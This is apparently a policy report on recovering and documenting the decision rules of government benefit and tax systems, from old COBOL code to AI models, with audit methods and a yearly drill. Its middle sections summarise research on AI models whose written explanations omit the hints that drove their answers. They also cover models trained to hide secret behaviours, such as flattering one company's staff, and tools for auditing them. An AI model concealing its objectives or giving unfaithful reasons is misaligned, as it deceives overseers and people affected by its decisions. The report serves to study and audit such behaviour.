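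IRS policy requires officials to keep an inventory of AI code developed specially for the agency, and of the data used to build and test it. This doesn't preserve commercial models that the agency rents, and Treasury now requires officials to justify in writing any purchase that isn't a commercial product. An agency can instead use a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, which the IRS has used for converting code. It can then keep the exact file and run it for as long as it has suitable machines and staff. It would also have to keep the surrounding software and settings, as the French tax authority's undocumented compiler showed.

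### The case that AI will be worse

Canada's immigration department refuses to use black-box models for decisions. The most basic argument for refusing is that skilled people with enough time can turn COBOL into a list of rules but can't do the same with a model's weights, although testing the model's outputs can reveal some of what it does. An agency that trains a model on past decisions and throws away the reviewers' notes could therefore start with rules that no one can recover, a point that a COBOL system took 40 years to reach.

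IRS officials also told GAO that the agency may not have enough data to retrain its AI models when a new tax law changes how people behave. In most of the agency's uses of AI for tax compliance, a model gives a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to audit. Each audit is also a training example, and the IRS does fewer audits as it loses enforcement staff. By contrast, a programmer can put a new tax rate into an old COBOL program without any record of past audits.

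The IRS has also lost people who knew how its AI worked. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who supported AI, by its own count. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in about a month, and officials struggled to answer questions about existing AI contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left. The cuts had causes other than AI and damaged the old systems too. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers an "AI boom" would help make up for the cuts.

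The agency's records of its AI also have gaps, although most of the projects are only a few years old. Work on a tool for spotting employees who might be security threats began in November 2022, but the tool didn't appear in the IRS's inventory until June 2025. GAO also found that the inventory was missing some tools for building criminal cases. An agency can't extract rules from a system that isn't on its list. With COBOL systems, it can at least check the list against the schedule of batch jobs.

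### The case that AI will be better

Most of the people who expect AI to improve matters are officials running AI projects, so they know the work and have an interest in its success. Kootz says his department's tools review cables faster and more consistently than a human team. Guy Cavallo, who was OPM's chief information officer, told Federal News Network that rewriting COBOL with AI would take fewer programmers without making oversight less rigorous.

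Stanley's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI* describes the kind of system for which AI could help most. His team had to reconstruct the "lost technical and functional baseline" of programs in COBOL and IDEAL, another old language, because the Air Force no longer had a reliable account of what they did. The team used several language models to work this out and rewrite the programs in Java. Stanley admits that a model's first Java version is often incoherent, and he gives no error rates. But for many old programs the realistic alternative is no documentation at all, so a flawed draft that staff can correct is an improvement, provided that nobody mistakes it for the finished list.

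The VA's contract review is evidence for plain-language prompts as well as against them. Law professors and procurement specialists could read Lavingia's prompt and identify its faults within months, whereas Citron never got Colorado's decision tables. The VA model also gave a reason for each contract it flagged, and from those reasons reporters found that it had flagged the ceiling lifts without identifying what they were. A COBOL program doesn't output a reason unless someone programs it to. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but it can still show a reviewer where to look.

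Prompts are also quick to change. Nevada can edit a sentence of its instructions and rerun old appeals to see what happens, whereas Oregon took most of 2020 to waive a one-week wait for unemployment benefits. This speed matters because slow change was better documented that year than forgotten rules were. But fewer people see each change to a prompt. CMS has to issue a numbered change request before a contractor edits a Medicare program, while two people could agree in conversation to remove the first item from Lavingia's list.

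COBOL is the wrong comparison for some work. A referee's judgement about whether someone had good reason to quit was never in a COBOL program, and two referees may disagree about it. If Nevada's tool applies the law more evenly than referees do, the state may end up with a better record of how it decides appeals. It could test whether the tool is more even by giving the same past appeals to the tool and to several referees who can't see each other's answers.

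### Which differences change the prediction

Code written by AI models should behave much like COBOL. It runs the same way every time, the agency can keep it, and an engineer can slice it to isolate the statements that affect a given result. Judging by COBOL, agencies will lose track of the code's rules if they stop updating the documents. This may happen sooner, because agencies may start without anyone who understands the program. If models make it easy to describe the code again after every change, agencies may do better than they did with COBOL, but only if somebody checks the descriptions.

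When an agency puts its policy manual in a model's prompt, random variation in the answers matters less than the supplier's control of the model. The agency can save every decision, so a different answer on a second run is a nuisance, not a loss of evidence. But if the supplier withdraws the model, the agency loses the part of the system that determined what "direct patient care" meant. Old COBOL systems offer no precedent for this. The agency can reduce the loss by defining its terms in the manual, so that the model has less to interpret and less changes when the supplier replaces it.

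Models trained on past decisions differ most from COBOL, and how much the difference matters depends on the task. The State Department has written exemption categories and people who can review a doubtful cable again, and it doesn't need to give the cable's author a reason they can appeal. Someone who loses a benefit does need a reason they can appeal. A score of 0.89 would not satisfy the judge in Idaho, who objected to budgets that the state couldn't justify even though it had the formula.

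Many agencies can avoid the choice by splitting the task. In *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Mello and Nagireddy think that language models are good at pulling facts out of a scanned payslip or a doctor's handwritten notes, but that subjective judgements are riskier to hand over. A model could read the payslip and ordinary code could then apply the income limit. The model might misread a number, but a clerk can check it against the payslip, and the rule stays in the code, where an engineer can find it.

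The IRS faces this choice with its mail. According to FedScoop, the agency has been preparing a tool that could either route each scanned letter as it arrives or "generate routing logic dictionaries", which are lists of what goes where. Staff could read the list, correct it and keep it if the supplier left. The list wouldn't cover letters that nobody foresaw, but the IRS could send only those to the model and have staff add an entry each time.

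## Recovering rules from an AI model

Nobody can read a rule straight from a model's weights, so an agency that wants to recover one has to experiment. It can ask the model for its reasons, change one fact in a case and compare the decisions, fit readable rules to thousands of the model's decisions, or examine the numbers inside the model. Asking requires only a text box, but examining the numbers requires a copy of the weights, which an agency that rents its model from a supplier doesn't have.

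### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model will give a reason for any decision when asked, unlike a model that only outputs a score, such as the State Department's cable model. To test whether these reasons match what drove the answer, researchers usually give a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches its answer to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

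Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put features such as an expert's supposed answer into the prompts and found that models' answers followed features that the explanations never mentioned. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tried it on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Its researchers put six kinds of hint into questions from two standard tests. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on the whole, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an official shouldn't assume a long explanation is complete.

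Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was a suggestion from the user. A caseworker's opinion in a claimant's file could similarly influence a model without being mentioned in its reasoning.

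Young also searched the text for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that saves only the final answers may therefore lose most of the evidence. These rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

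*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports explanations that didn't match the model's behaviour on ordinary test questions, with no hints added, so the problem could also arise in benefit claims, where nobody plants hints. Reasoning models did better but still failed sometimes. An auditor could catch the problem by asking contradictory questions, such as whether a claimant had good reason to quit and, separately, whether the same claimant lacked good reason. If the model answers yes both times, with a fluent argument each time, at least one argument didn't produce its answer.

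Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend explanations on practical grounds. They argue that a good explanation should help someone predict the model's next decision. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and had 18 models decide and explain them. Five other models then predicted the decision on the second case of each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is:

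gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. The explanations helped for every model tested, but most of the wrong predictions remained.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so it spared the women both times. An official who recorded the stated principle would have missed this pattern and written down a rule that the model didn't follow.

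Models are also poor at answering the question refused claimants ask most, which is what would have had to be different. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes models that had to change a case so that their own decision would flip. On data about people's incomes, they succeeded about 97% of the time when the change could be any size, but only 36% of the time when asked for the smallest change that would work. A letter from a model telling a claimant that $200 less in savings would have qualified them could easily be wrong.

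An agency that has trained a language model on past decisions can ask it how much weight it gives each fact. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such answers are, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained each model on 5,000 example choices by 100 invented people, who gave randomly set weights to things like a flat's size and ceiling height. The examples never stated the weights. The researchers then used the models' later choices to estimate the weights they had actually used. The weights the models reported had a correlation of about 0.5 with these estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. To give that training, an agency would need to know the true weights for some decisions, and if it can estimate them from the model's choices, it has less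 need to ask.

An official can't tell a true explanation from a false one by reading it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules about cases with ten labelled fields. They trained some to give the true rule as their reason, some to give a false rule and some to give no reason. An AI system then saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted others. It was right 81.8% of the time when the reasons were true, 73.1% when they were false, and between 73% and 75% when there were none. Asking a model is therefore an easy way to get candidate rules, but the agency has to test each one on cases.

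### Changing one fact and comparing decisions

The basic procedure needs no technical skill beyond the ability to send cases to the model:

1. Take a real case and run it several times, to see how often the decision varies by itself.
2. Change one fact, such as the claimant's age, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the changed case the same number of times.
4. Compare how often each version gets each decision, then repeat with other cases and other facts.

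In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had AI agents do this automatically. In one example, a short piece of code had two inputs named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 runs Google's Gemma model misstated what the code did. When an agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had misled it. An investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost $1 to $2, and could cost less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model.

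In another of their cases, a model invented a file name when the real one was missing. It did so because the prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. Whoever wrote the line presumably wanted tidy output. If a benefits agency kept its manual in a prompt, a similar line could lead the model to invent a wage when a claimant hasn't sent a payslip, and nobody reading the manual would expect that.

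Thirty runs are enough when a change moves the result from 26 to 1, but smaller effects need far more cases. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model approves 50% of claims from one group and 55% from another. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of claims needed in each group is about:

7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

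The 7.85 comes from the two risks the auditor chose. The usual correction for counting whole claims raises the required number to about 1,600. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many claims.

That calculation assumes the two groups contain different claims, as they would in records of past decisions. An auditor who can run the model can do much better by submitting each claim twice, with one fact changed the second time. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, and the change turns 5% of claims from refusal to approval. A random sample of 60 claims would then have a 95% chance of including at least one that flips, and one flip proves that the fact matters. Measuring how often it matters still takes hundreds of claims. If the model's answers vary at random, some claims will flip even when no fact changes, so the auditor also has to run the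 unchanged claim several times.

Testing facts one at a time also misses rules that depend on two facts together, as the cap and the $12 do in the invented benefit program. Trying all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts would cost about $10,500 at one cent per decision, which many agencies could afford. With 30 facts it would cost about $10.7 million. Real claims also contain amounts, dates and free text, and staff would still have to turn a million decisions into readable rules. Testing the 190 pairs of those 20 facts, starting from several different claimants, is more practical.

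Editing one fact can also produce a case that makes no sense, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' experience, and a model's answer to it may mean little. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) address this by specifying how the facts depend on each other. When one fact changes, the facts that depend on it are updated before a model writes the new version of the case. In tasks including job application screening, they found that commercial models reacted much less to demographic facts than other models, probably because of training the suppliers had added. An agency that changed a claimant's sex and saw no change in the decision might therefore have found a rule that the supplier added and could alter in the next version.

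### Fitting readable rules to the model's decisions

Surrogate rules are readable rules that somebody fits to copy a model's decisions. An analyst runs the model on many cases, records its decisions and searches for a short set of rules that reproduces them. The analyst then tests the rules on cases that played no part in the fitting:

fidelity = cases where the rules and the model agree ÷ all cases tested

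Rules recovered from a model with 97% fidelity would produce a different decision from the model's in 30,000 of every million cases. In a programme the size of Idaho's, with about 3,600 people, about 108 would get a notice explaining the decision in their case with rules that would have produced a different one.

High fidelity can also mean very little. If a model approves 97% of claims, the rule "approve everyone" has 97% fidelity but contains no policy. If location 47 accounts for 1 claim in 2,000, a surrogate that ignores it loses only 0.05 percentage points of fidelity, so a search for short rules with high fidelity will probably leave it out. An analyst should report fidelity separately for approvals, refusals and each small group that the programme treats differently.

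The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from stroke patients to predict death or disability. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a serious symptom that lowered the predicted risk, and left 8 unchanged. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each copy three times without knowing which had flaws. It could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

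Its surrogate rules accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' risk scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's simpler rules. These figures measure how closely the scores match, not how often the decisions do. The typical surrogate had 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. Liu and Yang accept that no doctor could take in such a description at a glance.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, missing only the smallest of the reversed symptoms. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the failures were real but small effects, and about 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of copies with no planted flaw. A script the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24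 planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the kinds of problem to look for, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a kind nobody had thought of. The planted groups were large, with 6% to 13% of patients in each, so Location 47 would be much harder to find.

Fidelity is usually lower when the cases are free text. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, fitted rules to small language models trained for six sorting tasks, such as spotting spam or abusive messages. Rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the models' decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. The variables come from inside the model, so this method needs the weights. They have names like "worse" and "amazing", but a variable can be active even when its word isn't in the message, so a clerk couldn't apply the rules by hand.

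Even high fidelity doesn't show that the rules rely on the same facts as the model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares open language models with the closed ones they stand in for, found that matching a model's predictions doesn't imply giving the same weight to the same parts of the input. If nearly everyone in location 47 works at one factory, a surrogate that adds $12 for the factory and a model that adds $12 for the location would agree on almost every claim until the factory closed.

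An agency can recover the exact rules of some models, such as random forests. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions. Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020 that an analyst can turn any random forest into a single tree that gives the same answer in every case, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey.

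But an exact tree can be unreadable. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) explains that a tree has to break a simple comparison between two numbers into many small rules, which tell a reader no more than weights would. One example is the one-line rule "approve if rent is higher than income". An ordinary tree can only compare one amount at a time with a fixed number, so it has to divide incomes into bands and set a rent limit for each. If incomes and rents are spread evenly over the same range, nine bands give 97% fidelity and 250 give 99.9%.

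### Should the agency have used a readable model?

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm, and that people should design models that are readable from the start. The use of surrogate rules to explain a model's decisions supports her argument. An agency shouldn't put these rules in a refusal letter unless they are good enough to justify the decision, and if they are, it could use them to make the decisions and drop the model.

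Among Liu and Yang's stroke models, a readable model did about as well as the least readable ones, which counts against the usual objection that switching from an opaque model to a readable one may mean more wrong decisions. They scored each model by how often it rated a patient who did badly as higher risk than one who did well. The logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each fact, got 0.794. The neural networks, the least readable of the four kinds, got 0.791 and 0.789. Rudin has the better argument for cases made of coded fields, as most benefit claims are. Canada's immigration department has shown that an agency can learn if-then rules from past decisions and have officials review them.

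The case for keeping the model is stronger for text. On five of Gao and colleagues' tasks, rules based on 32 words in the messages matched the model only 74.6% of the time, so a readable word list would be a poor replacement. An auditor may also have to examine a model that somebody else chose and won't give up. Surrogate rules are useful then, provided that staff investigate the disagreements. If the agency runs the model and the rules side by side, it can see exactly which 30,000 cases in a million they disagree on. Staff can group those cases by cause, as they would group mismatches between an old system and its replacement, and look for the missing rule.

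### Looking inside the model

With a copy of the weights, researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works through a case, and try to work out what they represent. This field is called interpretability. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates the activations into thousands of features, each with a description such as "criticism of government".

In the best-known test of whether this helps an auditor, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it text. This suggests that access matters, but we can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data using one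 game with four teams.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger version with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to reveal it. The investigator had ten guesses, and it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which didn't need the weights, sent the model many varied passages of plain text to continue and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly for the hardest.

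Like the rule for location 47, one hidden behaviour applies to a single group. Some of the models gave only praise to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation, and no tool that used the activations helped. A tool that got the models to write the user's side of the conversation did help, because the users they invented said they worked at Anthropic. With it, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An agency that has trained a language model on past decisions could likewise have it write typical cases and check whether any group appears surprisingly often.

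Zhong and colleagues measured more precisely what can be learned from looking inside a model. The most useful tools estimated how much each field of a case affected the model's answer. They were considerably better than decisions alone for identifying the fields in the hidden rule, but they improved predictions of new decisions by only 3 to 5 percentage points. It is much easier to learn that a model uses income than to find the income at which its decision changes. When the hidden rule involved four fields, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The auditing system saw just ten decisions per model, so an agency with thousands would do better. Several other kinds of tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit.

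These experiments all used behaviour that researchers had planted, which may be unusually easy to see. When Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading activations on behaviour that had arisen by itself, none helped an AI system predict the effect of changing a prompt. The tools often picked up the relevant fact and the resulting behaviour, but one that describes activations in plain English stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed. In Liu and Yang's study, access to the weights of two neural networks raised the match between the surrogate rules and the models' scores only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

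Interpretability tools have improved quickly, and a government auditor in 2030 may have much better ones. For now, having the weights is useful mainly because it lets the agency keep the model and continue experimenting with it.

### Exact rules, approximate rules and reasons

These methods can give an agency three results, none of which can replace another: an exact rule, which gives the model's decision in every case it covers; an approximate rule, which gives it in most cases; and a reason, which explains why the rule exists.

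| Method | What the agency needs | For an undocumented rule | For an unexplained rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A language model that takes questions | A candidate rule to test | A plausible reason with no authority behind it |
| Changing one fact | The ability to submit invented cases | Proof that a fact matters, and the exact limit if the tester searches for it | Nothing |
| Surrogate rules | Thousands of the model's decisions | An approximate rule, or an exact one for a forest of decision trees | Nothing |
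| Reading activations | The weights | A list of facts that probably matter | Occasionally a clue to the training data |

The methods work best in combination when a rule is undocumented. Suppose a model trained on past payments tends to predict more for location 47. Asking the model about its rules might not reveal this, and a surrogate would probably drop it, but a tester who submits the same claim from every location would see it in an afternoon. The tester might find that the model adds $11.40 to some claims and $12.30 to others, whereas the original program added exactly $12 after applying the cap. The model has only an approximate version of that rule, so the exact rule has to come from the old code or the payment records.

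No method can supply the legal authority for an unexplained rule. A model can generate a made-up reason for the $12, but legal authority exists only if somebody enacted or approved it. The agency has to look for it in the training cases and the notes of the people who decided them.

When a rule seems unrecoverable, an agency can test an AI model more easily than an old mainframe. It can run thousands of invented cases through the model in a day for a few dollars, without waiting for a test copy of a 1970s system. The agency therefore has more chances to find the rule within its budget, but only until the supplier withdraws the model.

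## Keeping a written copy of the rules that matches what the system does

An agency that has recovered its rules, from old code or from an AI model, can lose them again. Manuals stopped matching COBOL code because programmers could change the code without anyone updating the manual, and a list of rules kept beside an AI model will stop matching the model in the same way. An agency can test its records by asking whether its staff could decide next week's claims without the system, using only what is on file, and either get the same results or explain the differences.

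### What an agency has to hold

Staff would need four kinds of record:

- each rule in plain words, with its legal authority, the date it took effect and the official who owns it
- a set of cases with answers that people have settled
- the exact version of the model, the prompt and the manual in use
- a log that ties every rule change to a test

If nobody has found the authority for a rule, staff should write "authority unknown" in the entry, so that their successors don't assume somebody checked.

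People should settle the answers to the test cases before they see what the system decided. If an agency builds its test set from the system's past decisions, it counts every old mistake as a correct answer. Two people can decide each case separately, and a third can resolve any differences and write down why. Appeals are a good source of test cases because a tribunal has already settled them. The agency should also keep some cases out of the model's prompt and training data, since a model that has seen the answers can pass the test without applying the rules.

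The third item must include everything the model receives, not only the manual. Someone who kept only the prompt from the contract review at the Department of Veterans Affairs would not know that the script cut each contract off after 10,000 characters. A supplier may also sell successive versions under one name, so the agency needs the dated version. When the supplier retires a rented model, the settled cases are the best tool for choosing and checking a replacement.

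The log is the record that agencies are most likely to neglect. Suppose legal staff decide that the invented $12 supplement for location 47 is valid but that the $503 cap applies to the total. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old rule | Apply the $503 cap, then add $12 in location 47 |
| New rule | Add $12 in location 47, then apply the $503 cap |
| Authority | The section of the statute that caps every payment |
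| Approved by | Name of the owner, and the date |
| Expected effect | Lower payments in location 47 where high-quarter wages are above $12,766; no other change |
| Test | 500 settled cases run before and after; 9 results changed, all as expected |

Someone should write down the expected effect before the test. The $12,766 limit comes from the calculation, since those wages give a weekly benefit of $491, and adding $12 makes exactly $503. If a tenth result changes elsewhere, the programmer has altered something by accident. Checking for accidental changes matters even more with a prompt, where one new sentence can affect how the model treats unrelated claims. Staff should run the whole set after every edit, several times if the model's answers vary. They should also correct the settled answers that the new rule changes, but only after confirming each one.

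### Should the written rules run, or describe what runs?

An agency designing a new system has to decide whether the computer will run the written rules directly or run separate code, with the written rules kept as a copy. If the computer runs the written rules, nobody can change how it makes decisions without changing the text. A separate copy can go out of date as soon as someone in a hurry changes the code without updating it.

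An agency that uses ordinary code can either run its written rules directly or keep a separate written copy of what the code does. If it puts a policy manual in a model's prompt, the written rules determine only part of the outcome, because the model interprets any term the manual leaves open. If it trains a model on past decisions, it can only have a copy, in the form of surrogate rules that approximate the model, and these rarely match the model on every case.

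Making the written rules executable doesn't ensure that they include every rule the system applies. An agency also has to count any program around them as part of the rules, as the French tax directorate's driver program showed.

A separate copy also helps catch mistakes. If two people write down the law independently, one as a manual and the other as software, a difference between the versions means that one of them is wrong. When the text is also the program, there is no second version to compare, so a mistake in the text produces wrong payments without warning. An agency that uses its rules text as the program therefore still needs to check the results against cases that people have settled by working from the statute.

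### Rules as code in France and the Netherlands

Rules as code means publishing law or policy in a form that people can read and computers can run. Two European projects do this in different ways.

Denis Merigoux, one of the researchers who reconstructed the French tax calculation, helped create Catala, a programming language for statutes. He, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko described it in *Catala* (2021). A Catala file contains the text of the law, section by section, with the code for each section directly beneath it. A lawyer and a programmer can check the file together, one section at a time.

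Laws are hard to code this way in ordinary programming languages because laws put exceptions far from the rules they modify. Suppose section 10 of a statute caps the weekly benefit at $503, and section 31 raises the cap to $560 for claimants with three or more children. A COBOL programmer would merge the two into one IF statement. If the legislature later repealed section 31, someone would have to find and remove its traces from the code. In Catala, the programmer writes the $503 cap under section 10 and the $560 cap under section 31, marked as an exception to section 10. Catala then applies the correct cap. This design draws on the work of the law professor Sarah Lawsky, who argued in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017) that tax statutes already have this structure of defaults and exceptions.

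Catala programs also stop and report a conflict when two exceptions apply and neither has priority. If section 40 set a cap of $540 for disabled claimants, a disabled claimant with three children would qualify for both exceptions. Officials would then have to decide which section prevails and record the decision in the file. A COBOL program would apply whichever line came last, and the order of the lines would become an undocumented rule.

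Merigoux and his co-authors tried the language on a section of US income tax law and on French family benefits. While coding the family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. This is good evidence for writing the rules out a second time, though they could have found the bug using another language too.

The Dutch tax administration uses a rule language called RegelSpraak, a controlled form of Dutch with fixed sentence patterns and defined terms, as Corsius and colleagues explain in *RegelSpraak* (2021). In English, a rule might read, "The weekly benefit of a claimant must be calculated as the high-quarter wages of the claimant divided by 26." Specialists write these sentences in an editor that turns them into software.

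RegelSpraak is easier for policy officials to read than Catala's code and takes little training. But it looks like ordinary language and its meaning is narrower, so an official might read "divided by 26" and assume that the system rounds to the nearest cent, when the definition of the benefit allows only whole euros. Catala makes it easier to check a rule against the law, so an agency should choose between the two languages according to whether its staff find checking or reading harder.

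### Can language models draft the rules?

Few people can write rules as code, and the work is slow, so several groups have used language models to produce the first draft. The Beeck Center concluded from its 2025 experiments with GPT-4o that models could help turn benefits policy into code, but still needed outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the logic was complex.

Ahmed and Galib's COBOL experiment shows why an error rate for single rules can mislead. A cheap model found 92% of the listed rules, but programs written from extracted rules passed only 23% of their tests. Trivial faults caused some of those failures, but a model can also score well on single rules and poorly on whole decisions, because one decision depends on many rules.

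Suppose a model drafts each rule correctly 95% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and one claim uses 20 rules. The chance that all 20 are right is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

At 99% per rule, the chance rises to 0.82. Not every wrong rule changes the payment, so the results would be somewhat better than these figures. But an official who hears that a model is "95% accurate" at drafting rules should ask what share of the settled cases the finished program decides correctly.

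Models are more useful when the agency already has those settled cases. The agency can run each draft against them, trace every failure to a rule, and have a person correct the rule. Someone also needs to check the draft for rules the model left out or invented, since the settled cases may not include a claim that uses them.

### The objection that code removes judgement

Critics of rules as code argue that law depends on judgement, which a program can't exercise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A programmer has to decide this in advance, and the decision then applies to everyone. A park keeper can wait for the case, consider what the rule is for and listen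 to the person.

Unemployment law has many terms that need interpretation, including "good cause" for leaving a job and "suitable" work. A court can reinterpret these terms, but a program keeps applying the old interpretation until someone edits it. Writing the law into code may also give a programmer's reading of it undeserved authority, which was Citron's concern about Colorado.

Even lawyers disagree when they code the same provision. In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had legally trained people turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Checking the code for consistency made their versions more alike, but they still had difficulties with ambiguous wording and references to other parts of the law, which code checks could not resolve without legal analysis.

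Supporters of rules as code reply that a program can leave questions of judgement to a person. It can ask an official whether the claimant had good cause, record the answer and the reasons, and then do the arithmetic. They argue that this approach protects judgement by showing exactly where the law requires it.

The reply is convincing for amounts, dates and caps, but weaker for terms that look factual and still need judgement. Household size may seem like a number to enter in a box, but an official has to decide whether to count a claimant's adult son who sleeps at the claimant's home four nights a week. The program can include a prompt for that judgement only if someone has noticed that the term needs it. Even then, an official who sees only a yes-or-no box may exercise less judgement than one who writes a paragraph.

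The critics would have a stronger case if caseworkers would otherwise decide each claim by reading the statute, but in the agencies this report describes, software already decides most of the amounts. Decades ago, those agencies made the choices Hart worried about, in a programming language the public can't read. Publishing the choices as readable code doesn't make them right, but it lets a claimant's lawyer find and contest them. An agency should keep the statute as the legal authority, so that a court can overrule the code without anyone having to repeal it first.

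### A yearly drill

Whichever design an agency chooses, it should check once a year that the written rules still match what the system does. Staff can do this by deciding a sample of cases by hand:

1. Draw 400 recent cases at random and hide the system's decisions.
2. Give the cases to trained staff who have not worked on the system, along with the written rules and nothing else.
3. Have two people decide each case separately, naming the rules they used.
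4. Compare the first person's answer with the system's, and use the second person's answer to investigate mismatches.
5. Correct the rules, the system or the training, and log each change.

The choice of staff matters because a veteran will fill gaps in the document from memory without noticing. The drill is meant to test whether the document is enough for someone without those memories.

Suppose the first person's answers match the system on 372 of the 400 cases. Agreement is 93%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

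1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.025

Agreement over all recent cases is probably between 90.5% and 95.5%. If next year's staff match on 362 cases, or 90.5%, the agency can't yet conclude that its records have got worse, because the fall of 2.5 points is smaller than the margin of about 3.8 points for the difference between the two years.

The total can also hide a serious problem, as a high fidelity score can for surrogate rules. Suppose the system refused 40 of the 400 claims, and 20 of the 28 mismatches are claims that the system refused and the staff approved. The written rules then explain only half of the refusals. The agency should therefore report refusals separately here too, since refused claimants are the most likely to ask for the rule.

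The next step is to sort the 28 mismatches by cause. An invented set of results shows what the different kinds mean.

| What the investigation finds | Cases | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person misread a clear rule | 10 | The record is sound | Improve the training |
| Two people read the same rule differently | 8 | The wording is ambiguous | Have the owner choose a reading and rewrite the rule |
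| Staff followed the written rules, but the law supports the system | 5 | The copy is out of date or lacks a rule | Correct the copy and find out how it drifted |
| Staff followed the written rules, and the law supports them | 3 | The system is wrong | Correct the system and review past cases |
| Staff and system used different facts | 2 | One of them misread the evidence | Check how the system reads documents |

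The five cases in the third row are the early sign of drift. They are only 1.25% of the sample, but if the system decides 200,000 claims a year, the written rules would give the wrong result on about 2,500 of them.

When a task requires judgement, staff will disagree with each other as well as with the system. If two referees reach the same result on only 85% of appeals, the agency can't expect much more than 85% agreement between a referee and a model. It should compare the rate of agreement between referees with the rate between referees and the model before it concludes that the model or the manual is wrong.

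Like parallel running, the drill can miss rare rules and mistakes that both sides make. Staff should also decide a separate batch of cases built to trigger the rare rules, and leave these out of the 93% figure. To catch shared mistakes, legal staff should check a few dozen matching cases against the statute.

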